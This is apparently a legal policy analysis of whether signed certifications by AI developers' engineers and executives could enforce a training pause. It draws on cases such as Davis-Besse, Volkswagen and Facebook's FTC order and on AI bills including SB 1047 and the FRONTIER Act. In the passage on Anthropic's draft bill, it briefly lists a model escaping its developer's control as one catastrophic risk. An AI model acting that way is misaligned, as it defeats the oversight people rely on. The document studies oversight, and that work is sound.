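These studies are probably a better guide to how engineers would behave than to how chief executives would. An engineer who signs a short statement that he or she has not worked on a prohibited training run in the past month makes a simple claim about his or her own recent actions, much as the participants did. A chief executive who signs for the whole company vouches mainly for what other people did.

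## What happened when engineers and technology executives had to sign?

Engineers and technology executives have certified technical conduct for decades, but when their statements were wrong, the signature seldom exposed the problem. Workers found the damage at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant by chance, road tests revealed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, and an outside assessor reported the gaps in Facebook's privacy program. The best example of a signature requirement exposing a problem is the case of a cybersecurity director at a defense contractor who refused to sign, then lost his job and sued.

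### Davis-Besse: whether a reactor could keep running

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie, is the case here most like a training pause, because the regulator wanted the reactor shut down and the company wanted to keep it running. In August 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned that plants of this design could develop cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the reactor. It wanted high-risk plants to shut down and inspect the nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy, the owner, wanted to wait until a refueling stop the following spring, so it had to describe its recent inspections and justify the delay in writing, under oath or affirmation. The fullest account of what followed is a federal appeals court's opinion, which the NRC (2010) attached to a filing in its own case against one of the engineers, David Geisen.

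The earlier inspections had been poor. Leaking coolant had left deposits of boric acid on the reactor's lid, and engineers could examine the lid only with a camera pushed through small holes around its edge. Andrew Siemaszko, who had directed the cleaning in 2000, wrote in his first draft for the NRC that 95% of the nozzles had been inspected. A colleague, Prasoon Goyal, doubted the figure, and Siemaszko changed it to a "majority". When Rodney Cook, the contractor who was assembling the reply, asked what that meant, Siemaszko told him 90%. Goyal objected again. The final letter stated that the narrow gap above the lid "does not impede visual inspection".

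Each letter circulated inside the company with a "green sheet", a cover page that contributors and reviewers signed and dated. The sheet served as a sub-certification, though it wasn't called one. Geisen, a manager of design engineering, signed the first one for himself and for his supervisor. Goyal testified that he was uncomfortable signing because the letter misrepresented how thorough the inspections had been, but he eventually signed too, and his doubts stayed inside the company.

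The NRC was not satisfied, so Geisen told Siemaszko to draw up a table of the nozzles seen at each inspection, including the one in 1996, before Siemaszko worked there. At Geisen's trial, a government expert who had reviewed the inspection videos counted far fewer nozzles than the table listed.

| Inspection | Nozzles the company claimed to have viewed (of 69) | Nozzles visible on video | Nozzles visible well enough for the examination the NRC wanted |
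|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The company's safety case depended on the 1996 figure. If the nozzles had been sound then, no crack could have started before May 1996. The company calculated that a crack would take seven and a half years to grow beyond a safe size, so the reactor would have been safe until late 2003. But the expert counted 18 nozzles that the camera had missed in 1996, and a crack in one of those could have been years older.

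NRC staff could have discovered much of this from the videos. In November 2001 Geisen showed them excerpts, and one staff member testified that Geisen held the remote control and skipped from place to place. Geisen said he had shown the whole 1996 tape. When the same staff member watched the tapes during the later investigation, he saw "a lot more boron than we had expected". An auditor checking a training pause would have the same problem if the developer chose which job records to show.

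Senior NRC officials overrode a staff recommendation to close the plant immediately and let it run until 16 February 2002, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). During the shutdown, workers found five cracked nozzles and a cavity the size of a football. Acid had eaten through the carbon steel of the 6.5-inch-thick lid, leaving only a stainless-steel lining 0.24 to 0.38 inches thick. The workers noticed the cavity only because one of the cracked nozzles moved. The NRC's resident inspectors had not prevented the damage either.

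### Who answered for Davis-Besse

The NRC's investigators opened their case in April 2002, and a grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Cook in January 2006. FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million. Prosecutors relied on section 1001 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a federal agency about something material, so they did not need a special certification offense.

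A jury acquitted Cook in October 2007 and convicted Geisen on three of five counts. A jury convicted Siemaszko in a separate trial (Justice Department, *Former FENOC Employee Convicted for Concealing Information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2008). Goyal and three other employees signed deferred prosecution agreements, under which the government holds off charging someone who cooperates. Prosecutors had offered Geisen the same deal, which required him to admit to deliberately causing false statements, but he refused. The judge sentenced him to four months of home confinement, three years' probation and a $7,500 fine, and barred him from working for NRC license holders during the probation, according to the Justice Department. The sentence was mild for a case in which the regulator says it would never have let the plant run if it had known the truth.

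None of the three defendants was senior to Geisen, although the pressure came from above. Geisen told investigators that the site's vice-president was "very upset" when the NRC pressed for an early shutdown. In 2000, Siemaszko had put a hold on restarting the reactor because of the deposits. Geisen lifted it with a promise that the lid would be clean before the restart, but it wasn't. The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine* reported that Siemaszko also said managers had rejected his calls to clean the reactor. The company fired him and Goyal in September 2002. An engineer who raises a problem internally can still be convicted after helping to write the company's account for the regulator.

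Geisen argued that he had relied in good faith on people with first-hand knowledge. The government pointed to the captions he wrote for photographs of the lid. In one, he claimed that someone had "verified" that a pile of acid was not active or wet, but he admitted that he had consulted nobody while drafting the captions. The trial judge let the jury treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge if Geisen had been aware of a high probability that the statements were false, but warned that carelessness was not enough. The appeals court upheld this instruction and also thought the jury had enough evidence of actual knowledge, although the trial judge had called it "a close case".

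That precedent would help a prosecutor against an AI executive who signs without looking at the computing records. Geisen's lawyers warned of its dangers in a Supreme Court brief published by NACDL, an association of criminal defense lawyers. They argued that thousands of mid-level managers deal with government officials every day and that the courts' doctrine of deliberate ignorance is in disarray. The worry is reasonable for engineers, who would often have to sign for work they had only partly seen.

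### Volkswagen: a false claim that passed the official test

A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before it can sell a model in the United States, and its application must describe any software that changes how the emission controls work. Volkswagen's applications for its diesel cars left out code that recognized a laboratory test. The cars met the legal limits only during testing and polluted far more in ordinary driving, as EHN's *Volkswagen executives convicted in emissions fraud as fallout from diesel scandal continues* explains. The official test therefore appeared to confirm what the company had certified.

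Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Their 2014 report for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The company blamed technical faults for more than a year, then confessed to regulators in September 2015, when they were refusing to approve its diesel models for the next year. The threat to future sales led to a confession, which the existing certificates had not done. A pause law could similarly hold up a developer's next model release until the developer had answered the regulator's questions.

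American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison in 2017. James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, got 40 months, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had dealt with American regulators, got seven years. The German cases took much longer. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig sentenced Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, to four and a half years and Hanno Jelden, another senior engineer, to two years and seven months. Two others received suspended sentences of 15 and 10 months, according to Euronews' *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) put the damage to drivers at €2.1 billion.

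*Emissions fraud*, from heise online, reported that the German court convicted the four of fraud and held them responsible for the programming of the engine controls. Their guilt did not depend on who had signed an application in America. The court needed only ordinary fraud law to impose the strongest punishment of engineers in any of these cases.

The method that exposed Volkswagen would be harder to apply to an AI training pause. Volkswagen sold its cars to the public, so anybody could rent one and measure its exhaust. If a developer ran a forbidden training run and kept the model to itself, outsiders would have nothing comparable to test.

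### Facebook: the chief executive certifies privacy

Facebook's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied the Sarbanes-Oxley idea to a technology company's conduct. The FTC had accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 privacy order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. According to *In re Facebook, Inc* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019), the statement of the three commissioners who approved the settlement, Mark Zuckerberg and the company's designated compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the privacy program meets the order's terms. Each must also certify once a year that the company complies with the whole order. Staff who run the program sub-certify. Section 1001, the law Geisen was convicted under, covers false certifications.

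The FTC tried to make it hard for Zuckerberg to stay ignorant of privacy risks. The company has to assess the privacy risks of each new product in writing before launch, and the compliance officers combine these assessments into a quarterly report for him. "There's no ostrich defense," the head of the FTC's enforcement unit told NPR (2019). According to the FTC, only an independent committee of the board can remove the compliance officers, so Zuckerberg cannot fire them. A pause law could usefully give engineers who sign similar protection, which neither Goyal nor Siemaszko had.

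The order also requires an outside assessor, who must rely mainly on their own sampling and testing. Simons and colleagues predicted that any deviations from the order would probably be detected and corrected quickly.

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta, formerly Facebook, had failed to comply fully with its privacy order. The FTC cited gaps and weaknesses found by the assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, which thought that fixing them would take "substantial additional work", according to EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order*. The FTC also alleged that some app developers had kept access to users' private data until mid-2020, although Facebook had promised in 2018 to cut them off. It is hard to judge from outside how bad the gaps were, because the public version of the allegations is heavily redacted, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further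 Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023) notes. Meta's lawyer told the commissioners at a 2024 FTC hearing that the company "vigorously" disputes the allegations.

When the FTC announced the case, it did not accuse Zuckerberg or the compliance officers of signing anything false. The certificates may have disclosed the problems, or the signers may have honestly believed that the program was good enough. Whether a privacy program complies with an order is largely a matter of judgment, which protects a signer just as the word "effective" does in a section 302 certificate.

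The promised quick fix has not happened. The FTC wanted to tighten the order by, among other things, banning Meta from profiting from minors' data and stopping new products until the assessor confirmed full compliance. Bedoya (2023), one of the commissioners who voted to start the case, doubted that the alleged violations justified the rules on minors, because none of the problems that arose after the 2020 order had affected young users in particular. Meta went to court to stop the proceeding. An appeals court revived its challenge in 2025 (MLex, *Meta's US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived*, 2025), and on 12 November 2026 its lawyer was still arguing that a federal judge, not the FTC, had jurisdiction over the settlement (Mathur-Ashton, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, 2026). The dispute has lasted three and a half years,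 which is longer than many proposed pauses would last. A pause law would need to settle in advance which court hears such disputes, and how fast.

### Twitter: pushing the signature down

Twitter agreed to a similar FTC order in May 2022 and paid $150 million, after the FTC accused it of targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses that people had given for security. Elon Musk bought the company that October. Two weeks later, its chief privacy officer, chief information security officer and chief compliance officer resigned. News outlets published an internal message from a company lawyer, who warned that engineers would have to "self-certify" that their work complied with the FTC's requirements and other laws. The lawyer thought this would expose the engineers to personal legal risk. Musk's lawyer told staff that the order bound the company and that individual employees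 would not go to jail over it.

It is unclear whether any engineer at Twitter ever signed such a form, so the episode can't show whether engineers' signatures work, though it does show how a company might misuse them. At Facebook, staff sign sub-certifications and the chief executive signs a certification too. The arrangement described at Twitter would have replaced specialist review with certification by whoever wrote the code, just as the specialists were leaving.

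Employees did help Twitter comply with the order in another way. In February 2024 the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, told Congress that Musk had directed staff to give outside writers broad access to Twitter's systems, and that longtime security employees had limited that access to protect users' data. These employees apparently knew what the order required and had enough control over the systems to act on it.

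### New York's cybersecurity certificates

Since 2018, New York's financial regulator has required the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses to certify each year that they complied with its cybersecurity rules. At first, the chair of the board or a senior officer signed the certification. Several of the rules are concrete, such as the requirement for multi-factor authentication, where a user needs something like a phone code as well as a password.

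The regulator has punished false certificates fairly often, usually after something else, such as a security breach, drew its attention. The broker National Securities paid $3 million in 2021 after a series of breaches. It had certified compliance for 2019 without introducing multi-factor authentication everywhere it was required. The cruise company Carnival, which held a license to sell insurance, paid $5 million in 2022 after four cybersecurity incidents, and the regulator found that its certificates for three years had been improper. Robinhood's cryptocurrency business paid $30 million the same year for failings in its cybersecurity and anti-money-laundering controls, which the regulator found during an examination.

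The companies paid these penalties, and the officers who had signed paid nothing. The penalties also covered other breaches of the rules, so it is impossible to say how much of each was for the false certificate. The regulator only had to prove that the company had certified compliance when it was not compliant, not that anyone had lied. That makes such cases far easier to win than a prosecution under section 906, and probably explains why there are more of them.

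In 2023 the regulator changed the form so that the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer both sign. A firm that did not materially comply can instead file a written acknowledgment listing the rules it missed and when it will comply with them. This resembles the sworn explanation the SEC accepted in 2002.

### Defense contractors and the director who wouldn't sign

Companies that hold sensitive US military information must meet a federal cybersecurity standard with 110 requirements. They have had to report their own scores to the Defense Department, and since November 2025 the department has been phasing in contracts that require a senior official to affirm compliance every year. The main legal risk of a false statement is a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly deceives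 it. An insider can bring the suit on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money.

Brian Markus, the senior director of cybersecurity at the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, alleged that in 2015 he refused to sign documents stating that the company complied with federal cybersecurity requirements. He called its ethics hotline and filed an internal report, and the company dismissed him within about two months. He sued under the False Claims Act. The Justice Department declined to take over the case, so he pursued it himself, and the company settled for $9 million in 2022, after the trial began. Markus received $2.61 million. No court decided whether his allegations were true.

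Markus's refusal exposed the problem, as a refusal to sign should, but it succeeded for reasons that had little to do with the signature. He knew the facts, had a legal way to take them to outsiders and could expect a large payment if he won. Even so, he lost his job, and the process took about seven years. Goyal had similar knowledge at Davis-Besse but no prospect of a comparable reward, and he signed.

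MORSECORP, a smaller contractor, left a wrong score in place after learning the correct one. In January 2021 it reported 104 out of a possible 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired calculated the score as −142, on a scale that runs down to −203. The company did not replace the old figure until June 2023, three months after it received a federal subpoena. In 2025 the company itself, as in New York, paid $4.6 million to settle a case that a whistleblower had started. A deadline for corrections, which section 906 also lacks, would have made the eleven-month delay a separate violation.

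| Case | Who signed | What proved false or is in dispute | How it came out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 2001 | FirstEnergy under oath or affirmation; engineers on internal green sheets | How much of the reactor's lid engineers had inspected | Chance discovery of a cavity during a shutdown | $28 million from the company; two engineers convicted, one contractor acquitted, four deferred prosecutions |
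| Volkswagen, to 2015 | The company, in applications for US certificates | Omission of software that recognized emissions tests | Independent road tests, then a confession when regulators withheld approvals | Prison for two employees in the US and two in Germany; two suspended sentences |
| Facebook, 2020 onwards | Chief executive and compliance officers, with sub-certifications by staff | Whether the privacy program met the FTC's order | Outside assessor and FTC investigation | Allegations disputed and still in court in November 2026; no announced charge of false certification |
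| Twitter, 2022 | Engineers, according to press reports of a plan | Nothing established | Leaked internal message | No known penalty for any signatory |
| New York financial firms, 2018 onwards | Board chair or senior officer; since the 2023 change, top executive and security chief | Compliance with specific security rules | Security breaches and regulator's examinations | Companies paid $3 million to $30 million in the cases above |
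| Defense contractors, 2015 onwards | Company representatives; a senior official under the new rules | Compliance with the cybersecurity standard | Insiders' lawsuits, one of them after a refusal to sign | Companies paid $9 million and $4.6 million |

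## Can the law require AI developers' staff to sign?

Congress could probably require executives and engineers at AI developers to certify compliance with a training pause, and existing federal law would punish many false signatures. The main constitutional limit is that the government generally can't punish people for refusing to sign when the truth would incriminate them. The leading American AI laws and bills of 2026 do not appear to require a personal certification from a developer's own officers, though California came close to requiring one in 2024.

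### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, went through several versions in six months, and the first ones tied a signature to the start of training. According to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March text, a developer had to decide before training a very large model whether it could rule out certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. If so, the developer had to certify that finding under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it had to put safeguards in place and have its chief technology officer or a more senior officer certify compliance every year.

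The June text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) is probably the closest any American legislature has come to a training-pause certification. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million of computing power to train. Developers would have had to "refrain from initiating training" if there remained an unreasonable risk that the model's hazardous abilities would lead to a catastrophe. Each year, a senior officer would have had to certify under penalty of perjury that the company had met every requirement in the same section, including the ban on starting such training runs. Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison.

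However, the officer would have been swearing to a judgment. Competent engineers can disagree about whether a risk is unreasonable, so a prosecutor would have struggled to prove the certificate false, as prosecutors did in the Wilmington Trust case, where the loan rule was ambiguous.

Critics in the startup world claimed that the bill could send developers to prison for failing to foresee how other people would misuse their models. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie. He was right about honest mistakes, but California's perjury law gave signatories some reason to worry. It treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true as if the person knew it was false. An officer who honestly believed the certificate would still have had a defense, but one who signed for a whole company without checking would have faced more legal risk than under section 906 of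 Sarbanes-Oxley, which requires actual knowledge.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) gives the case for it: current and former employees of AI companies had warned that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, the bill affected only the most expensive models, and the risk assessments it required were broadly what developers already claimed to do. The committee also amended the bill, and its summary of the amended version lists a ban on using or releasing a dangerous model but no ban on starting to train one.

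In August Wiener removed the perjury penalty as well. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary for one of the sponsors, that the bill now created no new criminal liability. "Certifications" became "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the state attorney general. The existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would apply to these statements. Developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

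The version that the California Legislature passed at the end of August kept the signature. It required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials they reviewed, the tests they performed and any outsiders they relied on. Sarbanes-Oxley certificates contain no such description, and a pause law could usefully require one. An officer who had barely looked at the records would have had to admit it in writing or lie about something easy to check.

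The penalties were weak by comparison. The maximum for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing, that meant $10 million and $30 million. The developer would have paid, rather than the officer, and only if the violation had caused or threatened harm. An auditor who deliberately misreported could have been fined even if no one was in danger.

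The timing would have been a bigger problem for a training pause. The first statement was due within 30 days of using the model for something other than training or testing, and annual statements were required only while the model was in commercial or public use. A developer that secretly trained a forbidden model and kept it for further training and testing would never have had to sign a statement.

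Opponents kept objecting after the perjury clause was removed. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, on behalf of a coalition of business groups, acknowledged that the amendments "touched on" perjury and the timing of training, but still urged legislators to vote no. It objected mainly to making developers liable for what others did with their models, which it compared to holding an engine designer responsible for any dangerous car someone later built around the engine. It also objected to identity checks on cloud-computing customers, vague definitions, and the use of computing power as a measure of danger. The amendments did more to persuade Anthropic, which told the governor in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

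Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. He did not discuss the officer's signature, so the veto is poor evidence that certification is politically impossible, though the sponsors had given up the criminal penalty attached to certification before the bill reached him.

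### The laws and bills of 2026

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law by Wiener that took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and requires developers to report serious incidents. A developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53 does not require an officer's signature or forbid any training.

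New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its oversight office sits within the Department of Financial Services, which already requires the heads of banks and insurers to certify their companies' cybersecurity. The department would therefore have experienced staff to run a certification system for AI executives if New York wanted one.

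The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House in July, is the bill in Congress that would be most useful for a training pause. It would require outside evaluators to sign certifications, but not the developer's officers. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed evaluator to report at least every six months. The evaluator's lead partner would certify that the report was accurate and left out nothing material, that the evaluator was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the work followed the rules. Developers would also need an annual audit, certified by the lead auditor. They would have to name three people for the government to contact, but those people would not have to certify anything.

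A developer that knowingly published an inaccurate report on a new model, or materially misrepresented how it was responding to the evaluator's findings, would face fines of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. An evaluator could lose its license for a false report, but the bill sets no fine for evaluators.

The bill also contains something close to a training pause for a single developer. The secretary of commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage in certain ways. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The secretary could then issue a 90-day order and renew it repeatedly, making a new finding each time. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely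 on its outputs.

Anyone who willfully broke such an order, or directed someone else to, could get up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, the same as the lower penalty in section 906. The developer could also owe $10 million a day. A certification would add little to these punishments, for the same reason that prosecutors seldom bring false-certification charges when they can prove fraud. But it could force named people to find out what the chips were doing. The bill doesn't provide for certifications, but it lets the secretary define an order by the safeguards a developer has in place. The secretary might therefore be able to let some work continue on condition that named staff regularly signed a statement.

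If the bill passed, states probably could not add their own certification. The bill would bar them from imposing new duties on developers to disclose information about training when the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk, and a pause certificate fits that description fairly well.

Anthropic has circulated a competing draft. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and accept regular outside evaluations. The Commerce Department could stop a model's release or use only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches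 its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development. Neither account mentions developers' officers having to sign anything.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. The argument has some merit, because the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026 without any such statute. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than Obernolte's bill.

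An earlier outline, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, was closer to Sarbanes-Oxley. Each developer would name the officer primarily responsible for its safety framework and publicly certify that it was following the framework. Intentionally false statements would be illegal and carry civil penalties, but the developer would have 30 days to correct a violation. That period is generous but workable for a missing document. It would not undo a forbidden training run, because the developer would keep the knowledge it gained even if it deleted the weights in time.

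Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, all of which Sarbanes-Oxley also uses. The accord is not legally enforceable. The executives signed a promise about how their companies will behave, so an executive who breaks it has not made a false statement of fact. Trump then chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and will know the certification rules well.

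| Measure | Does a developer's officer sign? | Cost of a false statement | Is any training forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 text | Yes, under penalty of perjury | Up to four years in prison | Yes, where an unreasonable risk remains |
| SB 1047 as passed, then vetoed | Yes, without the perjury penalty | 10% or 30% of computing cost, only after harm or imminent risk | No general ban |
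| SB 53 (California) | No | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | No, but outside evaluators and auditors do | Up to $1 million a day | For unregistered large developers, or under an emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | None mentioned in published accounts | No figure in published accounts | Only if a judge halts a model |
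| White House accord | Only the accord itself | None | No |

### Signing because the company is listed

If an AI developer's shares are listed, its top officers may have to certify a training pause even without an AI law. Suppose the company's annual report says that it has stopped pre-training, and the claim would matter to investors. If the chief executive knows that this is untrue, the section 302 certificate is false, because it covers more than the accounts. This already applies to Alphabet and Meta, and has applied to Anthropic since November 2026. OpenAI was still seeking private funding in late September, when Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) that it wanted at least $30 billion.

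This route has gaps. The two officers certify only what the report contains, so if the report doesn't mention training, they certify almost nothing about it. The section 906 certificate is even less useful, because the accounts could accurately record the full cost of a secret training run as research spending. A newly listed company can also omit the section 404 assessment of its internal controls from its first annual report.

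Congress could close the first gap by requiring listed developers to report on their compliance with a pause. The existing certificates would then cover that reporting automatically, and a law of one or two sentences might be enough. But the requirement would not apply to private developers, and a company planning a forbidden training run would have a new reason to stay private. The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* proposes a certification designed for AI developers, which would avoid this problem but would need its own statute.

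### Laws that already punish false signatures

Prosecutors could punish many false pause certificates under existing law. Section 1001, which they used in the Davis-Besse nuclear case, makes it a crime to lie to federal agencies, even if the statement isn't under oath, and normally carries up to five years in prison. It would clearly cover a certificate that a pause law required developers to send to the Commerce Department, but not a company's blog post about its voluntary pause or, generally, a certificate sent only to a state official.

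Section 1001 would also apply to reports under the FRONTIER Act. The bill's own fines for false reports would fall on the company, but an employee who knowingly lied in a report to the Commerce Department could go to prison.

Congress could instead ask for a declaration under penalty of perjury. Since 1976, a federal statute (28 U.S.C. 1746) has let people use a signed, dated declaration wherever the law would otherwise require a sworn document, so an engineer would not have to find a notary every month. Lying in one is perjury, which is also punishable by up to five years in prison. Perjury is slightly harder to prove than a section 1001 offense, because courts traditionally do not accept the word of a single witness without supporting evidence. For a secret training run, computing logs or purchase records would normally supply that evidence. The solemn wording may make up for the extra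 difficulty, since an oath reduced lying in the experiments.

### Statements that are true but misleading

A signatory can mislead the government without committing perjury. The leading case is *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt, was asked under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich," he replied. This was true, but he had also held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out his conviction. It held that the perjury statute does not cover a literally true answer, even if the witness means to mislead, because the questioning lawyer can follow up.

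An engineer could certify that "no new training run began in March" when a run that began in February continued all month. The statement would be true but useless, because nobody follows up on a certificate. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a law against false statements to influence certain financial institutions and agencies did not cover statements that were misleading but true. The case concerned a Chicago politician who had told officials about one loan from a failed bank and left out two others.

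Congress can punish misleading statements, and many statutes do so expressly. Section 1001 also covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts generally require that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose it. A pause law should create that duty explicitly and prescribe the certificate's text, so that signatories can't choose their own careful wording.

### The right not to incriminate oneself

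The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. If prohibited training is a crime, a guilty engineer who is required to certify compliance must confess, lie or refuse. Whether the government could punish the refusal depends on which of two lines of Supreme Court cases a judge finds more similar.

In *Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1965), the Court struck down orders requiring members of the Communist Party to register with the government. Registering would have exposed them to prosecution, and the orders were aimed at a group already under suspicion. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), a professional gambler had failed to register for a federal gambling tax. Nearly every state banned gambling, and tax officials passed registrants' names to prosecutors. The Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination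 was a complete defense to the charge of failing to register.

In *California v. Byers* (1971), by contrast, the Court upheld a state law that required drivers in road accidents to stop and leave their name and address. The case involved a driver who had failed to do so. No single opinion had a majority, but four justices stressed that the law applied to all drivers, served mainly to settle claims for damage, and required them to disclose little that was incriminating in itself.

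A pause certificate falls between these cases. It resembles *Byers* in that training AI models is a lawful business, most signatories would have nothing to hide, and the main purpose would be to regulate an industry. But *Byers* concerned a name and address, which are neutral facts, whereas signatories would have to state directly whether they or their company had done something illegal. The problem would be worse if the law made any violation a crime and required every certificate to go straight to prosecutors. A court would probably uphold the requirement for staff in general but let a guilty individual refuse to sign.

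The privilege against self-incrimination doesn't allow anyone to lie. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), federal agents asked a union official whether he had taken money from a company, and he falsely answered "no". The Court upheld his conviction under section 1001 and refused to exempt bare denials of guilt. A guilty engineer could therefore decline to sign, but would risk prosecution by signing a false certificate.

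This makes it more important for a pause law to treat refusal as lawful. It also means the government could not force a guilty person to give the kind of sworn explanation that the SEC accepted from officers in 2002. Congress could compel one anyway by promising that prosecutors would not use it, or anything they learned from it, against the person who gave it. That promise would make junior engineers more willing to explain, but it could ruin a later case against them, so the information would have to be important enough to justify it. It would rarely make sense to offer the same promise to a chief executive who had ordered the run.

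Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court has held since 1906 that a corporation cannot withhold its records on the ground that they would incriminate it. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), it held that an employee who keeps those records cannot withhold them on the ground that he would incriminate himself. The government could therefore demand a developer's computing logs even if every engineer declined to sign. It could also demand a statement from the company. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Court indicated that a company must appoint somebody who can answer for it without incriminating himself.

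That rule is a problem for certification, because the employee least likely to incriminate himself may have known nothing about the training run. A company could cite the Constitution to justify replacing a guilty signatory with an ignorant one. The law could address this by naming the jobs whose holders must sign and requiring the developer to report every substitution.

### Protecting staff who refuse

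An innocent employee who refuses to sign has more to fear from an employer than from a prosecutor. California, where several of the leading developers are based, already offers fairly good protection. Its labor code bars employers from punishing an employee for refusing to take part in something that would break state or federal law. As early as 1959, a California appeals court let an employee named Petermann sue the union that had fired him after he refused to lie to a committee of the state legislature.

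These rules protect someone who refuses to sign a false statement. It is less clear that they help engineers who refuse because they don't know whether the statement is true, which is a good reason not to sign and the more common situation in a large company. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, but breaching a training pause might not count as such fraud. SB 1047 as passed would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who took safety concerns to the state, and would have required an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. It did not specifically mention people who declined to sign. The FRONTIER Act has no protection against retaliation, though it would leave general state employment laws in place.

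A pause law would need to protect employees who refuse to sign because of reasonable doubt from demotion and the loss of unvested shares, as well as from dismissal. Brian Markus lost his job at Aerojet Rocketdyne after refusing to sign and waited years for a settlement, and few engineers would want to go through the same.

### Staff and computers abroad

American law can require an executive in San Francisco to certify what the company's computers did in any country, because any false statement would be made in the United States. A certificate would need to cover subsidiaries and rented computing power explicitly, or a developer could train its model at a foreign affiliate and truthfully certify that its own data centres had complied. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would apply to affiliates, successors and anyone else who knowingly helped with the suspended work.

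When a developer rents computing power, a regulator could compare its certificate with the cloud company's records. If a customer rented enough computing power to train a very large model, SB 1047 would have required the cloud company to ask who the customer was and whether it intended to train one, and to keep the records for seven years.

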